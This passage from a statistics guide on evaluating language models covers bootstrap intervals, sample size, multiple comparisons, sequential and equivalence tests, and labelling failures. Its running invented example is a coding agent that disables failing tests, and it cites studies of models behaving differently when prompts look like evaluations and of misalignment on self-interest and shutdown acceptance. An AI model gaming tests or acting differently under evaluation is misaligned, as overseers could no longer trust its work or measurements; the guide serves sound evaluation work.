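| Cluster bootstrap | 95.2% | 5.9 points |
| Hierarchical bootstrap | 98.9% | 7.8 points |
| Majority label of the five runs | 0.0% | 8.9 points |

The majority-label interval always misses because it estimates a different quantity. With only two possible labels and a 70% chance of the right one, the majority of three runs is right 78% of the time, and the majority of five is right 84% of the time. The method would suit a product that takes a majority vote among five runs, but not one that makes a single call. In the invented data, it would count no failures, because no item failed in more than 7 of its 15 runs under either variant.

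The hierarchical bootstrap interval is too wide because it counts run-to-run noise twice. The variance of an input's average over five runs already includes one fifth of a single run's noise variance, and resampling the runs increases that contribution by four fifths. With the simulation's intraclass correlation of 0.025, the extra variance makes the interval about 31% wider, which matches the table.

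That correlation is very low, which exaggerates the differences between the methods, because drawing runs within an item would change nothing if repeats were identical. The correlation can vary widely on real prompts. Engineers at Indeed asked five models questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, with and without an instruction to think step by step, and used a paired cluster bootstrap for the difference in accuracy. On 1,351 mathematics questions, the intraclass correlation of the difference was 0.02 for Qwen 3 8B and 0.89 for Gemma 3 12B. Using five runs instead of one narrowed the interval by more than half for Qwen but by only 3% for Gemma.

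The simulation also had at least 100 inputs in every setting. The cluster bootstrap did less well in Anglin's simulation of 5 to 50 people who each wrote several texts, with an intraclass correlation of about 0.1. With about 30 texts per person, its coverage never reached 95% and was below 90% with fewer than 20 people. The hierarchical bootstrap did better. With 20 people and a small correction for rates near 0% or 100%, its coverage was 94.7%, compared with 91.7% for the cluster bootstrap.

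This advantage probably comes from two errors that cancel. With 20 clusters, the percentile method understates the variance by about 17%, while resampling the 30 texts adds about 22%. With three texts per person, resampling them adds about 50%, and Anglin found the corrected hierarchical interval too conservative in that case. An evaluator therefore cannot rely on resampling the texts to make up for having too few items.

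### What a resample can never contain

Variant A had no failures in 50 runs at temperature 0.3, so its failure rate is zero in every bootstrap resample. This distorts intervals for differences as well as for single rates. Variant B had 3 failures in 50 runs, and the bootstrap interval for the difference is 0 to 14 percentage points, while Newcombe's method gives −2.1 to 16.2. The bootstrap interval cannot extend below zero because B's resampled rate can never be lower than A's.

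A similar problem affects the comparison over all ten items. No item failed more often under A than under B, so no resample can show a higher failure rate under A. A resample shows no difference only if all ten draws land on items 6 to 10, which has probability 0.5^10, or about one in a thousand. This is well below the 2.5% needed for the interval to include zero. A two-sided test based on these resamples would give a p-value of about 0.002, compared with 0.034 for the paired t-test and 0.0625 for the exact sign-flip test.

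The bootstrap interval is too narrow here because ten items are too few to represent all the tasks an agent might face. Suppose deadline pressure reduced failures on a fifth of all tasks. A random sample of ten items would include none of these tasks 11% of the time, and resampling those items could not reveal that such tasks exist.

Adding items does not make the bootstrap interval much more reliable if almost all of them behave the same way under both prompts. Suppose an evaluator runs 100 items once under each prompt, and four fail only under B and none only under A. A resample omits all four with probability 0.96^100, or 1.7%, so the 95% interval runs from 1 to 8 points and excludes zero. But the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.125. The number of items on which the prompts differ is a better guide to the interval's reliability than the total number of items.

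This helps to explain a finding in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), which simulated small evaluations with one score per item in each condition. For paired yes-or-no outcomes, no version of the bootstrap reached nominal coverage, even with 100 items. Bowyer and colleagues had already found under-coverage for single rates. Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items. The accompanying software, evalstats, reports no statistics for fewer than 15, so it would not analyse the ten items here.

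The recommended alternative for paired yes-or-no data is an interval by Douglas Bonett and Robert Price. It adds one imaginary item that fails only under A and one that fails only under B, then applies the normal approximation. For the 100 items above, the interval is −0.7 to 8.6 points. It includes zero, so the evidence for a difference is weak, as it was with the exact test. Arawjo did not report tests of the methods for repeated runs, so the advice applies most directly to designs with one run per item.

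### Which repairs work

Part of the problem with few items is that the interval is too narrow. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) explains that the bootstrap standard error is too small by a factor of √((n − 1)/n), and that the percentile method in effect uses a normal distribution where a t distribution is appropriate. With ten items, the two errors together make the interval about 18% too narrow. If the data were normally distributed, a nominal 95% interval would contain the true value only about 90% of the time.

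An evaluator can correct for this by taking more extreme percentiles. For ten items, the 0.9th and 99.1st percentiles give an interval of 2.0 to 19.3 points, close to the t interval. The interval still excludes zero because no resample favours variant A, and the correction doesn't change the resamples.

The *BCa interval* (bias-corrected and accelerated) also changes the percentiles, but to correct for bias and skewness. In the invented data a few items have large gaps and none has a negative one, so the correction either leaves the lower limit at 3.3 points or raises it to 4.0, depending on how the software handles ties. For a cell without failures the correction is undefined, because all the resamples are identical. The engineers at Indeed warn that BCa estimates its corrections from the same data and is therefore least reliable in small, skewed samples, where it would be most useful. In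 their simulation it made no measurable difference for accuracy.

A *smoothed* bootstrap can add random noise to each resampled value. Arawjo found that this kept nominal coverage for continuous scores and rating scales, though the intervals became wider than necessary as samples grew. For yes-or-no outcomes, Anglin proposes adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure before resampling. With 0 failures in 50 runs, this gives an interval of 0% to 5.8%, which is far more sensible than the ordinary bootstrap's 0% to 0%. Adding two of each gives 0% to 9.3%, so the upper limit depends heavily on how many imaginary outcomes the evaluator adds. Anglin's simulations of this method used success rates between 50% and 95%, equivalent to failure rates of 5% to 50%, so they do not show how well it works for rarer failures.

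For clustered data, Anglin adds an imaginary person with one success and one failure. The equivalent here would be an eleventh item with one failure and one non-failure under each variant. Because this item has the same failure rate under both variants, adding it would raise the share of resamples with no difference, but only from 0.10% to 0.13%.

A Bayesian hierarchical model can allow for tasks on which deadline pressure reduces failures, even though none appeared in the sample. But with ten items, its estimate of how common such tasks are depends largely on the prior and the assumed shape of the distribution, and only more items would reduce that dependence. The model's advantage over the bootstrap is that the evaluator has to state these assumptions and can check how much the interval changes under others.

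### Ratios with a zero denominator

Risk ratios and odds ratios cause a further problem, because a resample may contain no failures under variant A. A's three failures all come from items 1 and 2, and a resample leaves out both items with probability 0.8^10, or 10.7%. In those resamples the risk ratio is infinite or, rarely, undefined because B has no failures either.

The upper limit depends on how the software handles resamples in which A has no failures. If it treats their values as infinite, the 95% interval has no upper limit, because these resamples make up more than 2.5% of the total. If it drops them without warning, the upper limit is 15, but this describes only the resamples in which A failed at least once.

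Researchers should therefore choose a rule for handling undefined resamples in advance and report how many resamples it affects. If a rate is undefined for any of the six models in *MisleadQA* (2026), a study of how misleading context affects language models, the study treats the average over models as undefined for that resample and leaves the resample out of the interval for that measure only. It also requires at least 20 separate clusters per model. Leaving out resamples does little harm when hardly any are undefined, but it can remove the entire upper tail when more than 2.5% are. In that case the risk difference is a better measure to report, because it is always defined.

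Refitting a logistic regression to each resample can produce unstable standard errors when the outcome barely varies in some resamples. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested whether models behave differently when a prompt looks like an evaluation, using 20 items with 84 responses each. For one effect on harmful compliance, the ordinary large-sample test gave a p-value of 0.025, while a bootstrap test that divides each resample's coefficient by its own standard error gave 0.18. The coefficient kept its sign in 99.5% of resamples, but some resamples had too little variation in harmful compliance to give stable standard errors.

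The study kept the p-value of 0.025 as its main result and attributed the other to a known weakness of the bootstrap. That explanation is plausible, but 20 items are also few for a large-sample test, so the lower p-value isn't clearly more trustworthy. The study reported both values, which at least lets readers see how fragile the result is.

### One resample for every temperature

Pairing works for any number of conditions. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, compared sampling temperatures for four open-weight models on coding, mathematics and reasoning questions. They tested 16 to 38 temperatures and typically drew 1,500 samples per question at each. Their measure, *pass@K*, is the chance that at least one of K attempts solves a question. If a single attempt at question i succeeds with probability P_i(T), the average over n questions is

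pass@K = (1/n) Σ_i [1 − (1 − P_i(T))^K]

In each resample, Orly and colleagues drew one set of questions and used it to recompute the score at every temperature. They divided each score by the score of a baseline that spreads its K attempts evenly over the temperatures. A resample with many hard questions lowers both scores, so the ratio varies much less than either score. Separate intervals for each temperature would have been wide and mostly overlapping, which could have hidden real differences.

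The calculation is simple to program. For each resample, the program counts how many times it drew each question, then multiplies that question's score at each temperature by the count. Using the same counts at every temperature keeps the scores paired by question.

The published bands extend one standard error to either side, so they correspond to roughly 68% confidence rather than 95%. They also rely on success curves that Orly and colleagues smoothed by assuming that each question has a single best temperature. An evaluator who suspects that failures rise, fall and rise again as temperature increases should use the raw rates instead.

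For the coding agent, the evaluator would draw ten items, compute the failure rates at 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0 from those same items, and record the change from 0.3 to 1.0. The same resamples could give an interval for how much the gap between the prompts widens with temperature. This requires a count of failures for each item at each temperature under each variant, so evaluators should save these counts. With ten items, the interval would have the same weaknesses as the one for the prompts.

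### When the bootstrap is worth using

Miller regards bootstrapping as "unnecessary unless a complicated sampling scheme or estimator is being used", because the central limit theorem already gives a standard error for an average over many questions. Indeed's own results support this for simple accuracy. With 200 inputs and five runs each, a normal approximation based on each input's average score had 94.7% coverage, compared with 95.2% for the cluster bootstrap, and the intervals were nearly identical in width.

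The engineers nevertheless recommend the bootstrap as the default because it needs no new formula when the design or the metric changes. Their example is Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. They knew of a standard formula for its error with one run per input, but no clean extension to several runs. The cluster bootstrap handled five runs per input without a new derivation and had coverage of 94.3% with 200 inputs. Mean cost and mean response time are simpler measures, but the underlying data are often skewed, which makes the normal approximation poor.

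Bootstrap intervals are convenient, but they can have poor coverage. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* bootstrapped the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy over four prompt variants. That gap can never be negative, and chance alone makes it positive even if all four variants are equally good, so its percentile interval will usually exclude zero whether or not the wording matters.

Miller's position is stronger for the difference between two failure rates. The formula gives the same answer as the bootstrap with less work when there are many items, and the t interval is at least wide enough to reflect the small sample when there are few. The bootstrap is more useful for statistics without a convenient formula, such as ratios of pass@K scores and agreement measures, provided that the failures are spread over enough items. An evaluator can check this by simulating data with a known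 difference and a similar number of failures, then counting how often the interval contains that difference.

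## Sample size, many comparisons and claims of no difference

### How many runs a comparison needs

The *power* of a test is the probability that it gives a significant result when a difference of a given size really exists. Evaluators usually plan for 80%. The observed difference varies around the true difference δ, and it is significant at the 5% level when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen 80% of the time, δ must lie another 0.84 standard errors above the cutoff, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. The true difference must therefore be 2.80 standard errors. With n independent runs in each condition, this gives

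n = 2.80² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / δ²

| True failure rates | Runs per condition | With Fisher's exact test |
|---|---|---|
| 2% and 12% | 98 | about 120 |
| 5% and 12% | 245 | about 275 |
| 2% and 5% | 585 | about 650 |
| 0.4% and 0.9% | 4,050 | about 4,450 |

Fisher's test needs more runs because it is conservative. The last row matches a calculation in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026), a study of whether retraining changes a model's tendencies, such as refusing harmful requests. Published studies often report changes of that size from far fewer replies.

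By the same formula, each cell of the invented data had too few runs. If the true failure rates are 2% and 12%, comparing two cells of 50 runs each gives a significant result only about half the time. Pooling over temperature raises the power to 93% if the runs are independent.

With ten runs per condition, a test can reliably detect only very large differences. If variant A never fails and variant B fails four times, Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.087. With five failures the p-value is 0.033, so B must fail at least five times for the difference to be significant at the 0.05 level. If B's true failure rate is 12%, it will fail five or more times in only about one in 270 batches of ten. For the test to have 80% power, B's true failure rate would have to be about 58%.

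### New items or more repeats

Repeated runs of the same items are not independent, so the evaluator has to plan the number of items and the number of repeats separately. Miller gives a formula for n items with K_A and K_B runs of each:

n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

The two z values are 1.96 and 0.84 for a 5% test with 80% power. The σ² terms are the average run-to-run variances under the two conditions, and ω² is the variance between items in the true effect of the prompt. Repeats reduce only the σ² terms.

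Miller's example has 198 items, with σ² equal to 1/6 under each condition and ω² equal to 1/9. Running each item ten times instead of once lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. (His assumed correlation of 0.5 implies an ω² of 1/12, which would give 12.9 and 6.8 points.) Even unlimited repeats could not lower it below 6.6 points. Using the same 1,980 runs per condition on 1,980 different items would lower it to 4.2 points.

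For a fixed number of runs, new items are never worse than repeats in this formula, and they are better whenever the effect varies between items. Repeats make sense when items are expensive to write. If a new item costs as much as c pairs of runs, one under each condition, the cheapest design repeats each item about

K = √(c × (σ_A² + σ_B²) / ω²)

times. In the invented data, the two σ² terms add up to 0.106 and ω² is about 0.009. An item that costs as much as one pair of runs justifies three or four repeats, while an item that costs as much as 20 pairs justifies about 15. To detect a gap of 10 points, the evaluator would need 90 items run once, 24 items run five times or 13 items run 15 times. The last figure is somewhat too low because the formula uses the normal distribution rather than the t distribution. All three are rough, since ten items say little about how much the effect varies.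 Miller recommends estimating the variances from earlier data with many repeats per item.

### Twenty variants and the worst of them

Suppose an evaluator tests twenty prompt variants that make no difference to the failure rate. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) makes the same point with 60 tests, which produce three false positives on average.

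Ranking the variants by failure rate causes the same problem, even without p-values. If all twenty variants have a true failure rate of 5% and the evaluator runs each 50 times, the highest observed rate will be 10% or 12% about two thirds of the time, and at least one variant will have no failures about 80% of the time. If the worst variant has 6 failures and the best has none, comparing them with Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.027, even though both have the same true failure rate.

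One protection against false alarms is to run a single chi-squared test on all the variants first, and to compare pairs only if it is significant. This is enough for three variants. If all three are equal, the overall test raises a false alarm only 5% of the time, and if one differs, a false alarm can come only from comparing the other two. But with twenty variants, one truly bad prompt can make the overall test significant and lead to 171 comparisons among the other nineteen, so those comparisons need their own correction.

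### Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5% by dividing the 5% cutoff by the number of tests, m. Holm's method gives the same protection and rejects at least as many null hypotheses. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/m, the second with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, rejecting null hypotheses until a p-value exceeds its cutoff.

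The *Benjamini-Hochberg method* limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. It compares the i-th smallest p-value with 0.05 × i/m, finds the last one that meets its cutoff, and declares that result and all those before it significant. These five p-values are invented:

| p-value | Holm cutoff | Benjamini-Hochberg cutoff |
|---|---|---|
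| 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.012 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 0.019 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.300 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Bonferroni leaves one result significant, Holm two and Benjamini-Hochberg four. Software often reports adjusted p-values, which the reader can compare directly with 0.05. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) gives the Benjamini-Hochberg formula, where the i-th adjusted value is the smallest of p_j × m/j over all j from i upwards. The fourth p-value above, 0.030, becomes 0.030 × 5/4 = 0.0375.

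Holm suits decisions where even one false alarm would be a serious problem, such as whether to block a release, while Benjamini-Hochberg is better for finding prompts to investigate further. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) compared them on data with planted effects and found that Holm flagged almost the same cases as Bonferroni. Benjamini-Hochberg found more of the planted effects, but a much larger share of the cases it flagged were wrong.

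Correcting for multiple comparisons also increases the number of runs needed. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculates that a Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons multiplies the required sample by 2.11. For 20 comparisons the factor is 1.9, so detecting a difference between failure rates of 2% and 12% takes about 187 runs per variant instead of 98. Tests on small samples of yes-or-no outcomes lose even more power because they are conservative before any correction. In Arawjo's simulations, the Holm correction had a false-positive rate of 0.2% with 15 items and 3.8% with 1,000, against a nominal 5%.

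The evaluator also has to decide which tests to correct together as a family. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) applied Benjamini-Hochberg separately to families of 20 tests, one family for each model and prompt level. *Resolution Diagnostics* declares its families before any p-values are examined, which prevents an evaluator from choosing the grouping that keeps a preferred result significant. In the invented data, the three temperatures form a natural family. None of the five tests in the section on contingency tables gives a significant difference at any temperature after either correction. The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test needed no correction because it was a single test of all the data.

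### Estimating how bad the worst variant is

The worst variant's failure rate is still exaggerated after p-values are corrected. Partial pooling, which the section on repeated runs applied to items, reduces the exaggeration by moving each variant's estimated rate towards the average. Suppose the twenty variants average 5% and their true rates have a standard deviation of 3 points. With 50 runs each, chance adds variation of about the same size, so the estimate for a variant that failed in 12% of runs moves about halfway to the average, to 8.4%. If the observed rates vary no more than chance alone would produce, the method moves them all to about 5%.

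Using a fresh sample requires fewer assumptions. The evaluator sets aside the runs used to identify the worst variant, then runs both that variant and the baseline again and makes one comparison. By the table above, distinguishing a 12% failure rate from a 5% rate takes about 245 runs each for the variant and the baseline.

Kaplan's study shows why the second sample matters. A preliminary run measured seven kinds of behaviour in a model retrained on harmful medical advice. The share of acceptable answers fell most, by about 18 percentage points, on questions about self-interest, such as whether the model would take resources it didn't need. Kaplan then wrote new questions on that topic, and the drop was 12 points. This is within the first estimate's interval of roughly 7 to 30 points, but some shrinkage is expected when a behaviour is chosen for its large change.

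### Single-character changes to coding prompts

Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026), in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, compared prompt variants on a much larger scale. They used 108 tasks in five programming languages from CWEval, a benchmark that checks whether code works and whether it is secure. For each token in a prompt, they made 18 variants, each with a small change at that token, such as one replaced character. Prompts averaged 100 to 146 tokens, depending on the model and language, so the average task had roughly 1,800 to 2,600 variants.

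The main experiment ran three models at temperature 0 with one completion per variant. Many changes altered the result, more often for the worse. Turning "otherwise," into "otherwiseV" led DeepSeek-Coder to leave out a check that stops an archive from writing files outside its folder. But a flip at temperature 0 does not show how much the failure probability changed. If one token decides the outcome, the result flips whether that probability rises from 49% to 51% or from 5% to 95%.

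As a check, Sternfeld and colleagues drew ten completions of every original and changed prompt at temperature 0.8. They used Fisher's exact test to compare each changed prompt with a pooled baseline of original completions, and applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction within each combination of model, language and metric. In every model and language, they again found tasks with many significant changes.

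This design can identify individual changes only when their effects are very large. If the check covered all 18 changes per token, each correction covered roughly 36,000 to 55,000 tests. Benjamini-Hochberg accepts a p-value only if it is at most 0.05 times the share of tests declared significant. With ten baseline completions and no baseline failures, the requirements are:

| Failures in ten runs of the changed prompt | Fisher p-value | Share of tests that must be significant |
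|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.033 | 65% |
| 6 | 0.011 | 22% |
| 8 | 0.0007 | 1.4% |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 0.02% |

A typo that raised the failure rate from 0% to 30% would usually go undetected, so an unflagged change may still be harmful. A larger baseline would make such increases easier to detect. For example, four failures in ten completions, compared with none in 100, give a p-value of 0.00004. Sternfeld and colleagues do not state how many completions their baseline contained.

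All the changes to a prompt are also compared with the same baseline, so if its measured failure rate is off by chance, many of them can look significant together. The study's main measure counts tasks with at least ten effective changes, but this threshold gives limited protection against false positives when each task has about 2,000 changes.

The data are better suited to estimating the average effect of a typo, because each task has around 20,000 completions of changed prompts. The main source of imprecision is then the original prompt's failure rate, which has a standard error of 16 percentage points if the prompt fails half the time and has only ten completions. A few hundred more completions of each original prompt would take little extra compute and make the comparison much more precise.

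### Stopping when the result is significant

Evaluators often check results as they arrive and stop once p falls below 0.05. Each check is another chance to get a significant result when there is no real difference. Testing at five equally spaced points raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 14%, and testing at ten raises it to about 19%. With unlimited runs and a test after every one, a false positive is eventually certain.

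*Group sequential tests* let evaluators check the results a planned number of times by using a stricter p-value cutoff. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) recommends Pocock's version, which applies the same cutoff at every check. For five checks, the cutoff is 0.016 instead of 0.05. An evaluation that never stops early needs about 23% more runs for the same power, but an evaluation usually stops much sooner when the difference is large. Arviv and colleagues also found that, on a leaderboard of 206 vision-language models, stopping once a model's interval had narrowed to ±2.5 points saved 80% of the cost.

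Pocock's method assumes independent observations and an approximately normal test statistic. Adding whole items at each look, with all their repeats, satisfies the independence assumption. Rare failures violate the normality assumption at the early looks, when there may be only one or two failures.

*Anytime-valid* methods let the evaluator check after every result and stop for any reason. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) uses an *e-process*, which works like a gambler's stake that starts at 1. If the null hypothesis is true, every bet is fair or unfavourable, so the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore reject the null hypothesis as soon as the stake reaches 20.

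To compare prompts A and B, the evaluator can take pairs of runs in which exactly one prompt failed and bet on which one it was. If the prompts are equally safe, each is equally likely to have failed. Betting half the stake on B each time multiplies the stake by 1.5 when B failed and by 0.5 when A failed. If B's 18 failures and A's 3 in the invented data came from 21 independent pairs, the bets would multiply the stake by 1.5^18 × 0.5^3, or about 185. But the pairs come from ten items, and *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* warns that related observations have to count as one unit. With one bet per item, the five items on which B failed more often would multiply the stake by only 7.6.

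*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that keep their coverage whenever the evaluator stops, so testing can end once the estimate is precise enough. Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, start from an ordinary test with a planned sample size. After each result, their method computes the probability that the finished test would be significant if the remaining data followed the null hypothesis, and stops when this probability is high enough. The survey *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) cautions that the savings from sequential methods depend on how difficult the comparison is. Comparing two prompts with nearly equal failure rates can use up the whole budget.

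### Evidence that two rates are equal

A large p-value is not evidence that two failure rates are equal, as the wide interval at temperature 0.3 showed. To claim that two prompts are equivalent, an evaluator first chooses a *margin* m, the largest difference in failure rate that would not matter. The *two one-sided tests* procedure then tests whether the difference is below m and whether it is above −m, each at the 5% level. Both tests succeed when the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely between −m and m.

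Showing that two variants' failure rates differ by less than a chosen margin usually takes many more runs than detecting a difference. If both variants fail 5% of the time, showing that they are within 2 points of each other with 80% power takes about 2,030 independent runs of each. Ruling out only an increase of 2 points or more takes about 1,470 runs of each. The margin should fit the baseline. Two points may be acceptable when the agent fails 5% of the time, but with a baseline of 0.5%, that margin would allow the failure rate to rise fivefold.

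Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original and found that none had a numerical margin set in advance. In Singh's own experiment, two ways of compressing a model differed by only 0.58 points on 1,000 mathematics questions, yet 9.1% of answers went from right to wrong and 8.5% from wrong to right. Singh calculates that showing equivalence within 2 points with 80% power would take 2,730 questions. However, the formula allows for the estimate missing the margin on only one side, so 2,730 questions would give about 60% power, and 80% would take about 3,780.

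The margin needs a reason independent of the results. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) set it at 5 points because the gap between its two groups of models was 30 to 48 points, and also reported results for 3 and 7 points. An evaluator who did not set a margin in advance can still report the smallest one the data would support. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls this an exclusion bound, because it rules out larger effects without showing that smaller ones are unimportant.

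### Comparing a model with itself

Equivalence tests depend on a correct standard error, which an evaluator can check by comparing two batches from the same model under the same settings. The true difference is zero, so about 5% of the 95% intervals should exclude zero. Kaplan's drift study did this for 40 combinations of model and settings. The intervals excluded zero in two of 40 comparisons on self-interest, one of 40 on accepting human oversight and none of 40 on harmful requests, for a total of three in 120. That total would be surprising if the real error rate were 10%, although two in 40 would not be.

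Such a check covers only the sources of variation that differ between the two batches. Kaplan drew both batches from the same server, but the unmodified model's results varied by up to about 3 points between servers. Some of the study's main comparisons used results from different servers, so their intervals leave out part of the uncertainty.

An earlier companion paper, *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026), added a second null comparison. It used a faster way of generating text that in theory leaves the model's output distribution unchanged, so any measured difference would point to a fault in the software. The comparison exposed two bugs during development. In the final test on a Llama model, the difference was −0.14 on a seven-point quality scale, with an interval of −0.27 to −0.01. This difference is statistically significant,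 but it falls within the margin of 0.3 that Kaplan had fixed in advance as too small to matter.

The drift study set no margin before its measurements and reports exclusion bounds instead. One of its models, Qwen3.5-9B, was trained on medical advice, three-quarters of it harmful. When it reasoned before answering, its rate of acceptable answers on self-interest was within 3 points of the rate for a copy trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, it scored 30 points lower than that copy. The 3-point bound was sound for the reasoning mode, which Kaplan tested, but anyone who relied on it to deploy the model without reasoning would have greatly underestimated the difference.

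## Labelling outcomes and reporting failure rates

The methods so far assume that every run is clearly a failure or not. In practice, the evaluator has to decide what counts as a failure and which runs to include in the total, and these decisions can change a failure rate more than the choice of statistical test.

### What counts as a failure

Suppose the coding agent leaves the failing test in place but adds a comment telling colleagues to ignore it. Failure is defined here as disabling a failing test, which doesn't cover this case, and reasonable judges could disagree about how to label it. The evaluator should write down a rule for such cases before seeing the counts.

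Ashrafi and Daneshjou (2026), in *From Mutation to Medication*, show how much the rule can matter. They described cancer patients to ten language models and asked whether a proposed drug suited the patient's genetic alteration. In the cases that tested for failures, a database curated by experts listed the alteration as causing resistance to the drug. The models chose between "strongly recommend", "consider", "insufficient evidence" and "do not recommend". These are two models' results on 312 resistance cases from the database CIViC:

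| Model | Strongly recommend | Consider | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.8% | 48.4% | 54.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.8% | 21.8% | 44.6% |

GPT-4o fails more often than Claude Haiku 4.5 if both "consider" and strong recommendations count as failures, but Claude Haiku 4.5 fails almost four times as often as GPT-4o if only strong recommendations count. Ashrafi and Daneshjou use strong recommendations as their main safety measure because "consider" can be defensible when the evidence of resistance is weak.

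Partial compliance causes the same problem. In his drift study, Kaplan counts hedged and conditional answers as not aligned, so a model that would accept being shut down only under certain conditions gets the same label as one that refuses. A change from acceptance to hedging then affects the rate as much as a change from acceptance to refusal, and a change from hedging to refusal doesn't affect it. Publishing the count for each category lets readers apply a different labelling rule.

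With open-weight models, an evaluator can avoid yes-or-no labels by comparing the probabilities the model gives to two fixed replies, one misaligned and one aligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) used this measure because the original model gave no misaligned answers in 400 samples, so its failure rate could not show small differences. The measure covers only the kinds of misbehaviour in the chosen replies.

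### Which runs belong in the total

Some runs are hard to score. The model may refuse the task, reach a token or step limit before it finishes, produce output that the scoring software can't parse, or write gibberish. In Broadwater's experiments, described earlier, gibberish counted as a failure. It usually doesn't in studies of *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave more broadly. In these studies, a judge typically scores each reply from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and a reply counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) explains that the coherence threshold keeps gibberish and refusals from counting as harmful.

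The threshold can also change the denominator. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) tested two fine-tuned models with 1,200 replies each. One gave 54 misaligned replies out of 918 coherent ones, and the other gave 47 out of 1,039. The misalignment rates are 5.9% and 4.5% of coherent replies, or 4.5% and 3.9% of all replies. Using all replies as the denominator reduces the gap between the models by more than half.

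*Conditional misalignment* (2026) excludes replies with a coherence score of 50 or less, then those without an alignment score, which include replies that the judge marked as refusals. In some experiments, it first excludes replies that consist of code or recipes. One variant requires a coherence score above 99, so its rates are not directly comparable with the others. Excluding refusals can also raise the measured rate of misalignment when the model gives no more misaligned replies than before. If 5 of 100 replies are misaligned and a new prompt turns 50 of the harmless ones into refusals, the measured rate rises from 5% to 10%.

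Excluding incoherent runs can create a temperature effect in the same way. Suppose an evaluator runs an agent 200 times at each of two temperatures and gets these invented results:

| | T = 0.7 | T = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear failures | 20 | 20 |
| Clear non-failures | 176 | 80 |
| Incoherent runs | 4 | 100 |
| Failure rate, incoherent runs excluded | 10.2% | 20.0% |
| Failure rate, incoherent runs count as non-failures | 10.0% | 10.0% |
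| Failure rate, incoherent runs count as failures | 12.0% | 60.0% |

With the incoherent runs excluded, the chi-squared test gives a p-value of 0.02 for a difference between temperatures. With those runs counted as non-failures, the failure rate is 10% at both temperatures. Both calculations are correct. The 10% is the chance that a single run causes the harmful outcome. If the product discards incoherent output and tries again, the 20% failure rate among coherent runs is closer to what users would experience at the higher temperature.

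Runs truncated at the step limit are harder to interpret because the failure might have come later. An agent may disable a test only after it has tried and failed to repair the code. Suppose 20 of variant A's 147 non-failures in the main data set had reached the step limit. A's failure rate would be 2.0% with those runs counted as non-failures, 2.3% with them excluded, and 15.3% if all would have failed. The last figure is higher than variant B's 12%, so the evaluator could not tell from these data which prompt is worse. The evaluator could rerun those episodes with a higher limit.

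An evaluator should report the failure rate with and without the doubtful runs, and the number of doubtful runs in each cell. If the conclusion is the same either way, it hardly matters whether those runs are included. Losing runs to a server outage is usually harmless when the variants are interleaved, but a provider's content filter may block one prompt more often than another, so the evaluator should put blocked runs in their own category.

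### Correcting for an imperfect judge

A judge's *sensitivity* is the probability that it flags a real failure, and its *specificity* is the probability that it passes a run without one. If the true failure rate is p, the judge flags a share r of all runs, made up of real failures that it catches and clean runs that it flags by mistake:

r = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives

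p = (r + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that act as judges. The denominator, *Youden's J*, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags failures and clean runs at the same rate.

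Suppose the judge in the invented experiment has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, so J is 0.88. Variant B's observed failure rate of 12% becomes 0.10/0.88, or 11.4%, and variant A's 2% becomes zero. A judge with this specificity would wrongly flag about 3 of 150 clean runs, the same as the number of failures observed under A.

The risk ratio is very sensitive to the judge's specificity. At 99%, the corrected rates are 1.1% and 12.4%, a ratio of 11. At 98%, the ratio is infinite, and at 97% the formula gives A a negative failure rate, which the evaluator would report as zero. The risk difference, calculated before any such rounding, stays between 11.2 and 11.5 points at all three specificities, so it is a much safer summary.

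When failures are rare, the evaluator can remove most false alarms by having a person read every flagged run, only 21 in this case. Missed failures are harder to find. If the person also read 60 of the 279 unflagged runs and found no failures, the other 219 could still contain about a dozen.

### Uncertainty about the judge

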